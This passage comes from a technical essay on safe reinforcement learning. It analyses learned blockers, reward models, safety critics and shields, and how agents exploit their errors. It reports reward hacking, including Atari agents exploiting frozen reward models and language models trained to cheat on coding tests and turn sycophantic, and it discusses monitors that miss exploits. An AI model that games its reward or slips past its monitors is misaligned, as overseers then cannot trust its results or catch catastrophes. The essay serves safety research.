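A held-out test does not establish that assumption, because it measures the average error rate. An expert might always fail in one rare kind of state and never elsewhere. If that state makes up one in 1,000 test examples, the average error rate is 0.001, but the theorem requires *ε* = 1. The bound then becomes 12,000, which is uninformative because the discounted total can never exceed 100. An agent that steers toward the road's edge also puts the expert in situations that a good driver rarely meets, where the average is least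 informative.

Using experts with success rates of 60% and 30%, Peng and colleagues found that weaker experts led to more accidents in training. The result supports the direction of the theorem but does not test the size of the bound.

The human version by Li and colleagues has a similar theorem, with a separate limit *κ* on the unsafe actions that the person fails to stop. This limit must also hold in every state. The published formula has *ε*² where the proof has *ε*. If *ε* and *κ* are both 0.001, and *γ* and *K* are as before, the bound is about 10 according to the proof but 0.2 according to the published formula.

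Gadipudi and colleagues use a less demanding assumption for their robots. They average the squared amount by which the agent breaks the filter's rules over a chosen set of practice states, then multiply that average by *C*. *C* is the largest ratio, over all regions, of how often the deployed agent visits a region to how often the practice set does. The same kind of ratio limits how far a miss rate can grow when a policy changes. The developers can keep *C* down by including many near-collisions in the practice set, but they still have to know roughly where the agent will go.

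### A fault in the blocker or in the reward

The agent would gain by provoking the driving guardian into taking over even if the guardian classified every action correctly. Replacing the guardian with a better driver would make the problem worse, because it would increase *D*, the difference between what the guardian earns and what the agent could earn alone. The fault is mainly in the reward, which credits the agent for the guardian's driving.

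The guardian's design is arguably also at fault, since a blocker's design includes what it does after it stops an action. If the guardian made an emergency stop that ended the episode, the agent would get no credit for the guardian's driving. Li and colleagues object that a developer cannot instantly stop and reset a real car on a road. An emergency stop can also discourage the agent from doing the task, as it did with the lander that never landed.

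Another option is to give the agent no reward while the guardian drives. This removes the agent's most direct incentive to provoke a takeover, but some incentive remains. If the guardian takes the car through a difficult junction and hands it back on a clear road, the agent can still earn reward on a stretch it would not have reached alone. An intervention penalty has to outweigh that advantage too.

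## Atari reward models: a learned classifier kept fixed or retrained

If an agent finds gaps in a fixed blocker, the obvious remedy is to keep retraining the blocker as the agent changes. The closest controlled test used reward models, which are neural networks that learn from human judgements how much reward an agent should get. Atari agents persistently exploited some of these models once the models stopped learning, but not while an annotator kept correcting them. But each correction came only after the agent had started exploiting the gap, and that delay may be unacceptable for a blocker.

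### How a reward model's errors differ from a blocker's

A reward model replaces the environment's own reward, so if it wrongly gives five points to a worthless state, the agent gains five points by going there. A blocker's mistake adds no reward of its own. When the Road Runner blocker missed a death, the extra points came from the game, and the Pong agent would usually have earned nothing by taking an action its blocker wrongly allowed.

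An agent should therefore find more errors worth exploiting in a reward model than in a blocker that makes mistakes equally often, so experiments with frozen reward models probably exaggerate how often a frozen blocker would be exploited. They also understate the harm, because an Atari agent that exploits a reward model only scores fewer points until someone corrects the model, while correcting a blocker doesn't undo a catastrophe it has already let through.

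### A new agent trained on the best frozen model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model learned to predict these choices using the formula

chance of preferring clip 1 = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

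where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. In most of the experiments the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player.

In each round of training, the agent played for 100,000 steps with the reward model fixed, the annotator compared clips from that play, and the reward model trained again on all the comparisons so far. A full run had 500 rounds and 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

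The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained, even though having a finished model from the start should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

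The frozen model had worked well for the agent it was trained alongside. That agent may never have reached the model's remaining loopholes, but the new agent explored differently and found them. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the timing of the model's rewards, which matched the real score fairly well over long stretches of play but less well over short ones. In some games, an agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late.

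The researchers froze only one model per game, and their plots of the exploitation show one run for each of the three games. But they chose the best model available, which should have made freezing more likely to work. A blocker that performed well with one agent could fail in the same way with another, even on the same task.

Retraining helped because the annotator could rate an exploit lower once it made up a noticeable share of the agent's play. Exploitation persisted only after the labels stopped. Even with retraining, the score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

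Retraining could not correct mistakes that the annotators kept making, because more labels of the same kind would only have reinforced them. In experiments with human annotators, the annotators for Pong and Breakout favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Checking old labels carefully can matter as much as collecting new ones, as it probably did in Road Runner.

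### When retraining teaches the exploit

In some settings a frozen model is safer than one that keeps learning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studied four gridworlds and three simulated robots in which the observed reward contained a loophole. For example, a faulty sensor gave the Ant robot a large bonus when it ran fast and hit the ground hard.

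For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model on experience from before the agent had exploited anything, then froze it. The agent continued learning from the model's predictions instead of the observed reward. In five of the seven tasks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers point out that if the model had kept learning from the observed reward, it would have learned to predict the bonus too, and the agent would have pursued it.

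This differs from the Atari result because the Atari annotators could mark an exploit as bad, whereas the new labels here would have come from the same faulty reward that the agent was exploiting. Retraining a blocker carries the same danger if a developer automatically labels every action that caused no alarm as safe, because each missed catastrophe then becomes a training example that makes the blocker more likely to miss similar ones.

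The frozen model also failed in a gridworld called Absent Supervisor. The shortest path there crosses a cell that the agent should always avoid, but the observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present during the model's training, but only half the time afterwards. Nine of the ten agents trained on the frozen model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In Ant, one of ten agents got a predicted reward far above anything it could really earn, while its true performance collapsed.

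Opryshko and colleagues propose a compromise in which the reward model keeps learning, but only from experience that passes a check. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then scores both copies with its current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. In all seven tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. In one task, Tomato Watering, the check needed a model of the environment that the exploit could not fool.

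The copies have to train long enough for their behaviour to change. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single update, the check did not reliably prevent exploitation. By the time the agent's behaviour had visibly changed, its value estimates and reward model already favoured the exploit. The full check made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

A check like this could stop an agent from learning to repeat a catastrophe that its blocker missed, but it would not prevent the first one because it examines experience the agent has already had. It also relies on the reward model ranking the exploit below honest behaviour. In Road Runner, a model trained on the ordinary score would probably not rank repeating Level 1 for points below honest play.

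### Retraining on exploits found in advance

Developers can also search for gaps before the main training run. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the Hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model's errors for high scores. A second network, the Auditor, learned to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker received less reward when the Auditor detected an exploit, so each had to adapt to the other.

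The researchers then used the results in two ways. In the first, they retrained the reward model once on the Hacker's exploits and used it to train a fresh language model. In the second, they kept the original reward model and reduced its reward whenever the Auditor flagged a suspected exploit. They measured how often the trained models cheated on coding tests and how often they gave up a correct answer because a user disagreed, which is a form of sycophancy. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models tested.

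| Training | Cheating on coding tests | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.1% |
| Original reward model | 56.9% | 67.6% |
| Reward model retrained once | 32.3% | 43.1% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 18.4% | 36.4% |

A single round of retraining removed much of the exploitation, but a lot remained. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a policy can eventually get around a one-time repair, while the Auditor gives continuous protection. Their comparison does not support the claim about the Auditor. The Auditor checked every answer but was frozen throughout the main training run, so the experiment compares two fixed defences.

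The Auditor probably did better because it had access to the reward model's activations, which contained information about the exploits that did not show up in the final score. Among high-scoring answers, the reward model gave genuine ones an average score of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave the same two groups 0.89 and 0.21. Retraining the reward model in the usual way evidently recovered only part of the information in its activations.

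Even so, cheating rose from 3.8% to 18.4% under an Auditor that missed only about 5% of coding exploits in a test. You would expect this if training favoured the exploits that the Auditor missed, but the researchers did not check whether it did.

They also kept a store of old exploits that the Auditor still missed and mixed them into its training so that it would not forget them while learning new ones. Cutting the store from 1,000 examples to 250 raised the final rate of cheating on coding tests from 18.4% to 25%. A developer who retrains a blocker only on its latest misses could similarly reopen gaps that earlier rounds had closed.

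### A repair that left the concept unchanged

A simple game called *Humans* shows how retraining can fix an agent's behaviour without teaching the classifier what the designer meant. Small human figures enter from the left, and the player must get them off the right side of the screen. One key drills through obstacles in their way. Another blows up the figure in front, killing it and any others nearby. A yellow bar grows with each figure saved, and a large yellow frowning face appears after an explosion.

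The game's designer trained a classifier on recordings of good play to recognise the moment of a rescue. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate on held-out recordings. But it had mostly learned to detect the growing yellow bar, and the frowning face put a large patch of yellow over that bar. An agent trained on the classifier's output quickly learned to blow up every figure. The held-out recordings could not have revealed this because they contained no explosions.

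The designer repaired the classifier without new human labels. A second classifier easily distinguished the agent's high-scoring screens from those in the original recordings, a sign that something might be wrong. The designer then added the agent's screens to the training data as examples of low reward. An agent trained on the corrected classifier pressed the drill key constantly and saved nearly everyone.

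This repair assumes that an unfamiliar way of scoring is bad. If the agent had discovered a better way to save people, the same procedure would have taught it to stop using it. It is safer to use the comparison to alert a person, who can judge whether the new behaviour is an exploit.

A reader who reran the code found that the corrected classifier still relied on the bar. When the bar grew but nobody had been saved, the classifier's response was 0.578 before the repair and 0.597 after it. When someone was saved but the bar did not grow, the response was almost zero both before and after. This held for every number of added examples the reader tried, up to 720. This is probably because the bar grows with every rescue in actual play, so the agent never produces a screen that could be used to train the classifier to tell the two apart.

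The reader then edited some frames to show a rescue with a motionless bar and labelled them as successes. With as few as 40 of these, the classifier began to respond somewhat to rescues without the bar. Its response to the bar alone also fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although nobody had labelled the bar alone as a failure. This is one informal test of a very simple game, but it shows why adding examples that the agent would never produce can help.

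Such examples for a blocker might be edited frames that show the Coyote catching the bird in places the agent has not yet visited. Labelling only the deaths in the top right corner might prevent deaths there but still let the agent die in the top left. In Space Invaders, the overseers did something similar by starting episodes under barriers the agent had been avoiding.

### What it costs to call people back

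Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time needed to train a blocker:

cost = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the overseers took about 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one catastrophe in every 166 observations and needed 120 catastrophes. That comes to a little over four hours. A trained Pong agent attempts a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days.

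Repeated periods of human oversight therefore require more human time as the agent gets safer. Even in the 110 days, most of the attempts would be ones the blocker already catches. If it missed one attempt in 1,000 (an illustrative figure), a person would have to watch without a break for about two and a half years to see one miss.

The time needed to collect examples falls again once the agent is exploiting a gap. If the agent died once every 200 frames, as it does in Road Runner without protection, collecting 120 examples would take just over five hours. People can then find the problem easily, but the agent has already caused most of the harm they were supposed to prevent.

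A developer can collect examples faster by using a catastrophe-loving agent like the one in Pong while a person blocks its attempts. If the agent attempted a catastrophe on every tenth frame, the overseers could collect 120 examples in 16 minutes. But those examples would show only that agent's ways of causing a catastrophe, and the agent in the real training run might find others.

Labelling fewer, better-chosen observations could also save time, but Ibarz and colleagues report that choosing clips on which several reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing clips at random.

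### Why the correction comes late

The worked example with *kD* = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million starting chance can show how late a correction might come. The table gives the point at which people reviewing a random share of the episodes would expect to have seen their first missed catastrophe, assuming they always recognise one.

| Episodes reviewed | Update | Agent's chance of taking the route | Expected misses so far |
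|---|---|---|---|
| All | 920 | 1% | 1 |
| One in 10 | 1,160 | 10% | 10 |
| One in 100 | 1,440 | 63% | 100 |

Labelling and retraining take more time. Even if people review every episode, the agent's chance of taking the route would grow from 1% to 50% during a delay of another 460 updates, and there would have been about 69 misses by then.

The Atari experiments had both kinds of delay. Ibarz and colleagues cut labelling from roughly 50 comparisons per round to about five as training went on. Near the end, an exploit that took up 1% of the agent's play had only about a 10% chance of appearing in a round's labelled clips. Human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent played around 4.8 million frames in between. An agent that died as often as an unprotected Road Runner agent would die 24,000 times between corrections.

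A developer can shorten the delay by stopping the run at the first miss and restarting it only after repairing the blocker, so the agent can't repeat the catastrophe in the meantime. But someone has to notice that first miss, and the agent may find another gap after the restart. Even if every repair works, the run will have at least one catastrophe for each gap the agent discovers. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, people have to find the gaps before the agent does, either in a simulator or by having a person do the blocking.

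## Ensembles and safety critics that err towards blocking

Retraining corrects a blocker only after it has missed a catastrophe. Some designs try to prevent the first miss by making the blocker overestimate danger, especially for actions the agent is starting to favour. These designs have reduced failures in simulated robots, and the agents often learned at least as fast as unprotected ones, although stricter settings slowed them down. But those agents generally lost reward when they failed, so the results provide little evidence about an agent that gains from its blocker's mistakes.

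### How a safety critic works

A safety critic estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure later on. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one using only a signal that shows whether the agent has failed. The critic learns to match this target:

target = 1 if the agent has failed, and *γ* × the estimate for the next state and action otherwise

A failure raises the estimate for the step before it, then for the step before that, and so on. The blocker rejects any action whose estimate is above a threshold.

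The discount factor *γ* makes distant failures count for less. By default, *γ* is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.1. An action that is certain to cause a fall six steps later gets an estimate of 0.12 and is blocked, but if the fall is seven steps away, the estimate is 0.08 and the action is allowed. The blocker then has to prevent the fall by blocking a later action, when the robot may have less room to recover.

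The estimate also depends on what the agent does next. A careful step beside a pit looks dangerous if a reckless policy takes the following step. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to avoid this pessimism by training the critic on the behaviour of policies it was already filtering, in practice tasks where failure did no harm. The critic then filtered the agent's actions on a harder version of the task. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one without the critic.

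They also prove that the discounted chance of failure stays below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover every state and action the agent meets later, which rules out distribution shift. The proof also assumes that any action that can cause immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the proof does not cover an action with a 5% chance of an immediate fall.

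### Raising the estimate where the agent is heading

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, made their critic pessimistic on purpose. Training minimises

*α* × (average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for the current policy's actions) + ½ × average squared error

where the error is the gap between the estimate and its target. The part multiplied by *α* raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers it for actions already in the record.

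If the critic stored a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero would give

estimate = target + *α* × (current share / recorded share − 1)

The shares are how often the current policy takes the action in that state and how often the action appears in the record. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set *α* to 0.5. If an action makes up 10% of the record, its estimate rises by 0.25 when the agent now takes it 15% of the time and falls by 0.25 when the agent now takes it 5% of the time. The critic can therefore underestimate the risk of an action the agent now takes less often, although the average adjustment over the current policy's actions is never negative.

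In principle, this defends well against exploitation. In the worked example with *kD* = 0.01, the agent's chance of taking the catastrophic route rises from one in a million to 2.7 in a million after 100 updates. If the record gives every past update equal weight, the route's current share is 1.6 times its recorded share, which adds 0.29 to its estimated risk. That is enough to block the route long before anyone is likely to have seen a miss, even if the critic has learned nothing about the danger.

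However, a real critic is a neural network trained on samples, and an action this rare would appear in only about one sample in 370,000. The adjustment also applies only in recorded states, so it gives no direct protection in states the agent has never visited. And it raises the estimate for any action the agent is quickly taking up, even when that action is a better way to do the task.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried *α* values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with each. According to the formula, the largest value should add a hundred times as much risk as the smallest. The formula may therefore describe the trained network poorly, or the benefits may come mainly from other parts of the method.

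### Picking the least risky of 100 actions

When the critic rejects an action, the program draws another from the agent's policy. The threshold for acceptance changes during training:

threshold = (1 − *γ*) × (*χ* − recent failure rate)

Here *χ* is the share of episodes in which the developer will accept a failure. In the main experiments *χ* was 0.03 and *γ* was 0.99, so the threshold could never exceed 0.0003. If more than 3% of recent episodes ended in failure, the threshold became negative and no action with a valid probability estimate could pass.

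An overcautious critic could therefore halt the program. To prevent this, Bharadhwaj and colleagues limited the program to 100 tries and had it execute the action with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate did not meet the threshold. The Road Runner blocker had a similar rule and could also let through an action it had rated as dangerous.

Choosing the action with the lowest danger estimate also tends to select actions whose danger the critic underestimates. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 equally dangerous actions, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The chosen action's estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low on average, even if the agent has learned nothing about the critic's weaknesses.

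### A bound that the published settings cannot meet

Bharadhwaj and colleagues state an upper bound on the new policy's chance of failure after each update:

chance of failure ≤ *χ* + *ζ* − *Δ*/(1 − *γ*) + √(2*δ*) × *γε*/(1 − *γ*)²

*ζ* is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and *Δ* is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk of the agent's actions, relative to its previous behaviour. *δ* limits how far the policy can move in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *ε* is the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state.

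The researchers set *δ* to 0.01, and the only limit they can give for *ε* in advance is 2. The last term is then 2,800, which is useless as a limit on a probability. To cancel it, *Δ* would have to be about 28. But *Δ* is calculated from probabilities, which are at most 1, so it cannot be more than 2. Even if *Δ* were 2, *δ* would have to be about 200 times smaller to cancel the last term.

The true value of *ε* may be much lower than 2, but the last term alone is greater than 1 unless *ε* is below about 0.0007. The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the threshold, but with a limit of 100 tries, some may not. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

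Exploitation would weaken the bound further. If the agent moved towards actions whose risk the critic underestimated, *Δ* could become negative. An average underestimate of 0.001 would add 0.1 to the bound.

### Fewer failures, but not none

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the conservative critic on five simulated tasks: two in which a vehicle or point avoided traps, two in which a robot arm pushed a block, and one in which a four-legged robot walked. It reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. One of those earlier methods, which used 20 critics to measure uncertainty, also eventually reduced failures to almost none, but the conservative critic did so much earlier.

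Failures continued even with *χ* set to zero, though the average failure rate reportedly fell quickly after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. The critic learns about danger from failures, so an agent that starts with no earlier data has to fail a few times.

In all five tasks, a failure ended the episode, so the agent lost any reward it could still have earned. The results therefore show that the method works when training already discourages failure, but not whether it works when the agent gains from failing.

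### Four classifiers and a simulated look ahead

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined a learned blocker with learned models of the environment. They trained four classifiers on the same human labels, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Before each action, the program simulates what the agent's policy would do over the next several steps. It averages the classifiers' danger ratings at each simulated step and takes the highest average. If this exceeds a threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and executes its first action.

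This blocker is cautious mainly because it looks ahead and because the penalty rises sharply near danger. In one task, the penalty was 0.91 points for a danger rating of 0.91 and 93 points for a rating of 0.93, while reaching the goal earned 100. Using four classifiers adds little caution because the blocker averages their ratings and the threshold is high, at 0.96 in three of the five tasks and 0.99 in the others. If three classifiers rated a step at 0.99 and the fourth at 0.85, the average would be 0.955, and a threshold of 0.96 would let the step pass.

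Xu and colleagues compared their method with the human intervention scheme from the Atari experiments. They gave both methods the same blocker and the same planner for replacing actions. They report catastrophes only in graphs, without numerical totals.

| Task | Earlier scheme | Look-ahead method |
|---|---|---|
| Puck that can stop at once | Avoided catastrophes | Almost none |
| Puck that stops slowly | Did not prevent them effectively | Almost none |
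| Robot arm and two walking tasks | Did not prevent them effectively | Fewer than the earlier scheme |

A blocker for the slow puck needs to look ahead because the puck takes about 13 steps, and about 0.16 units, to stop from full speed. A blocker that reacts only at the edge of the obstacle is too late, even if it classifies every state correctly. Ten steps of look-ahead at full speed cover 0.25 units, which leaves room to brake.

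The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier scheme. Xu and colleagues labelled only the obstacle as dangerous. A human overseer would normally brake before reaching it, and the classifier would learn to do the same. The new method also used a different penalty and added a bonus for exploring safe but unfamiliar areas, so the improvement may not have come from look-ahead alone.

All of these protections depend on the same four classifiers. If all four rate a catastrophic state as safe, the simulated look-ahead detects no danger and the penalty for dangerous states stays close to zero. The agent still lost 100 points and the episode ended when it hit the obstacle, so training discouraged even the collisions that the blocker missed. When the researchers removed the penalty for dangerous states in one test, the agents still learned to avoid the obstacle to some extent, because the blocker's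 errors let them hit it and lose points.

### A safety policy outside its experience

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) describes a failure caused by distribution shift. The researchers first trained a safety policy to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, along with five critics for each measure of risk. They then froze the safety policy and its critics and trained a second policy to drive the cart to different positions. The safety policy took over when its critics predicted that it would need more than 70 steps to return to a safe state, or that the system would come too close to its limits. It handed back control when the predicted number of steps fell below 30.

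The critics' predictions were already cautious, because the program used the average of the worst tenth of the predicted outcomes. Even so, the number of mistakes in a run ranged from zero to 27 and depended heavily on which of the four pretrained safety policies the run used. One of these policies had no mistakes in any of its three runs.

Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the program had detected the danger, but too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly just before the mistake. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the second policy, which had its own goals, went to states the safety policy had rarely visited during its training. The critics' disagreement is indirect evidence for this explanation.

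This was distribution shift rather than exploitation, because the second policy earned reward for reaching its target positions and gained nothing when the pole fell. A fall ended the episode, and with it any further reward. If the researchers had repaired the safety policy in those states, the second policy would still have had a reason to go there.

### When every member misses the same thing

The cart experiment suggests a simple improvement, treating disagreement between critics as a warning. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. It adds a multiple of the critics' standard deviation to their average estimate. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, three critics estimate a risk of 0.02 and a fourth estimates 0.30. The average is 0.09, so the action would pass. Adding two standard deviations raises the estimate to 0.33 and blocks the action.

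If all four critics estimate 0.02, however, the standard deviation is zero and the action passes whatever its true risk. Such agreement is more likely when the critics learn from the same data. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained the members of each ensemble on the same batches and varied only their starting weights. Different starting weights can lead critics to make different guesses about unfamiliar states, but they do little to prevent errors caused by a mislabelled frame or a misleading cue that appears in every member's training data.

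Suppose each of four classifiers misses about 10% of catastrophes, and the blocker acts if any of them raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, all four miss only about one catastrophe in 10,000. But if 1% of catastrophes get past all four and the other errors are independent, the ensemble misses about 1%, and adding more classifiers hardly helps. An agent rewarded for those catastrophes could learn to cause only that kind, as it could with a single blocker.

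Training an ensemble's members on different data, or giving them different inputs, should make them less likely to miss the same dangers. Neither method can help with a danger that appears in none of the data.

### Errors that improve the agent's score

Many of these methods also use the critic's estimate as a penalty, so the agent tries to maximise

reward − *λ* × estimated risk

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If *λ* is 100 and the critic estimates a 5% risk as 1%, the agent's score for that action is four points too high. As with a reward model, the error itself makes the action more attractive, even if the failure earns nothing. But a real failure usually costs the agent its remaining reward, and a critic that is still learning can correct its estimate afterwards.

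*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason agents keep breaking safety limits during training, even when a safe optimal policy exists. This is consistent with agents favoring actions whose costs the critic underestimates, but a critic can also underestimate risk because it has seen too few failures.

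No one appears to have published a direct test of this in 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Researchers could train some agents with the critic's risk estimate in their score and others with the critic acting only as a filter. If the first group moved further towards actions whose risk the critic underestimates, that would be evidence of exploitation.

### What the agent loses to caution

A critic that underestimates a risk may learn from the resulting failure, but if it overestimates a risk and blocks the action, the agent never learns that the action was safe. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues could make the overestimate worse. If the agent keeps proposing a blocked action, that action remains a large share of its current proposals but a shrinking share of the recorded data, so the action's estimated risk keeps rising.

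In experiments, this caution made agents perform worse or learn more slowly. In a task where a robot hand had to turn a cube, the agent trained by Srinivasan and colleagues dropped the cube less often than an unprotected agent but performed worse. Xu and colleagues found that lowering the danger rating at which their large penalty started slowed learning, and that lowering it beyond a certain point prevented no more catastrophes.

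On the cart, using a threshold of 30 steps for both taking over and handing back control prevented every mistake, but the agent reached very few of its target positions. With thresholds of 70 and 30, it reached about 70% of them, compared with 98% for an agent with no protection. Some targets were close to the limits of the track, and the safety policy kept the cart away from them. Equal thresholds worked best for safety in a drone task, so the right setting may depend on the system.

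*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tries to reduce this drawback by letting the agent explore risky behaviour in a learned simulation. In the real environment, a pessimistic critic switches control to a conservative policy when needed to keep the total cost within a budget. The agent can therefore discover better behaviour that a search restricted to known safe policies might miss. But it can discover only what the simulation represents correctly, and the simulation is also a learned model with gaps.

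## Shields whose guarantee covers every policy

How often a learned blocker's mistakes matter depends on how the agent behaves. A shield is meant to remove that dependence. Its designers compute it from a model of the environment that lists the possible outcomes of each action and their probabilities. If the model is correct and the designers have set the shield's risk limit properly, the chance of a catastrophe stays below that limit whatever policy the agent learns.

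### Computing a shield by hand

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe the procedure in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The designers mark the unsafe states, calculate each action's risk of eventually leading to one, and forbid actions whose risk is above a limit.

In an invented example, a robot carries boxes along a raised platform with an inner lane, an outer lane and a narrow strip at the edge. The only unsafe state is a fall. In the inner lane, the robot can stay in lane or move out, and both always work. In the outer lane, moving in works 95% of the time, and driving on takes the robot safely to the end 80% of the time. If either fails, the robot slips onto the strip. On the strip, moving in works 90% of the time and driving on works 60% of the time. If either fails there, the robot falls.

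An action's risk is the chance of an eventual fall if the robot takes that action and then always takes the safest action available. The calculation works backwards from the fall. On the strip, moving in has a 10% chance of causing an immediate fall. In the outer lane, moving in leads to the strip 5% of the time, so its risk is about 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. That slightly raises the risk on the strip, because a robot that gets back to the outer lane can slip again. Repeating the calculation until the risks stop changing gives these values.

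| Position | Action | Risk of a fall | With a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner lane | Stay in lane | 0 | Allowed |
| Inner lane | Move out | 0.52% | Allowed |
| Outer lane | Move in | 0.52% | Allowed |
| Outer lane | Drive on | 2.1% | Forbidden |
| Edge strip | Move in | 10.5% | Allowed as the least risky |
| Edge strip | Drive on | 40% | Forbidden |

The designers do this once, before training, and the shield then applies the table at every step.

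If designers cannot predict how something in the environment will behave, they can assume that it always makes the worst possible move. Pranger and Könighofer did this for a gridworld with a patrolling adversary and set the limit to zero. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, which caught an unshielded agent throughout training.

### Risk that builds up over a run

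The 1% limit in the table applies to each decision separately. Suppose boxes in the outer lane earn extra reward. Each trip out and back has a 0.52% chance of ending in a fall, and the shield allows every trip. After 100 trips the chance of a fall is 41%, and after 1,000 it is 99.5%. Training would push the agent to make as many trips as it could, even though the shield had calculated every risk correctly.

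This shield is memoryless, so it bases each decision on the current state alone and does not account for the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* notes that memoryless shields take less space to store, which is one reason to accept this drawback.

With a limit of zero, the shield would keep the robot in the inner lane, so no sequence of permitted actions could lead to a fall. But the robot could never collect a box from the outer lane.

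*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. After each action, the shield assigns a remaining budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by each state's probability, must not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also cover the risk of the safest way to continue from there.

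With a 1% budget, the robot can make one trip. If it returns without slipping, it has about 0.50% left, but another trip needs 0.52%, so the shield lets it make the second trip with a probability of at most 96%. After that the budget is gone. The total chance of a fall stays at or below 1%, however much reward the robot gets for the boxes.

### Safe in every environment the data allow

The robot example assumes that the designers know exactly how often the robot slips. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drop that assumption and learn a range for each probability. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and count the outcomes. For each possible outcome, they calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical range that contains the true probability with at least 1 − *τ* confidence. Any environment whose probabilities all lie within these ranges counts as possible.

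The shield then has to be safe in all of them. It calculates the risk of a state as

risk(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe, and otherwise the minimum over actions of the maximum over possible environments of the expected risk at the next state

The minimum is there because the agent can always choose the safest action, and the maximum is there because the environment may be the worst one consistent with the data.

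If the model has *ψ* transitions, the confidence that every range is correct is at least 1 − *ψτ*. A model with 20 states and four actions has up to 1,600 transitions, so an overall confidence of 95% requires *τ* to be about 0.00003. If the designers try an action 1,000 times and never see it cause a fall, the range for the chance of a fall still extends to 1.1%, and the shield has to allow for that, even though a simple estimate would be zero. After 20,000 tries the upper end is 0.055%. Bringing it down to one in a million would take about 11 million tries of that one action. By comparison, raising the overall confidence from 95% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of tries needed for a given range.

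The 95% confidence level applies to the data the designers collected before training. If the true environment is in the set, the limit holds for every policy that obeys the shield, so the guarantee does not weaken as the agent changes. A held-out test of a learned blocker cannot provide such a guarantee. If the true environment is outside the set, the guarantee fails, and the agent has the whole run to find the error. With 95% confidence and a 1% limit, the overall chance of a violation could be almost 6%, which is high for a catastrophe.

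Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. They compared it with shields that used the estimated probabilities without ranges. At small and moderate sample sizes, agents using these comparison shields often broke the safety limit, although they often earned high rewards. This is consistent with agents favouring actions whose risk the shield underestimated, but the researchers did not test for it.

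The robust shields met the limit wherever the researchers could build them. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples produced ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the reward rose towards what an agent earned under a shield that knew the true probabilities. The experiments are much weaker evidence of safety than the proof, because each safety measurement used only 45 episodes, 15 from each of three runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 6%.

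### A shield that learns alongside the agent

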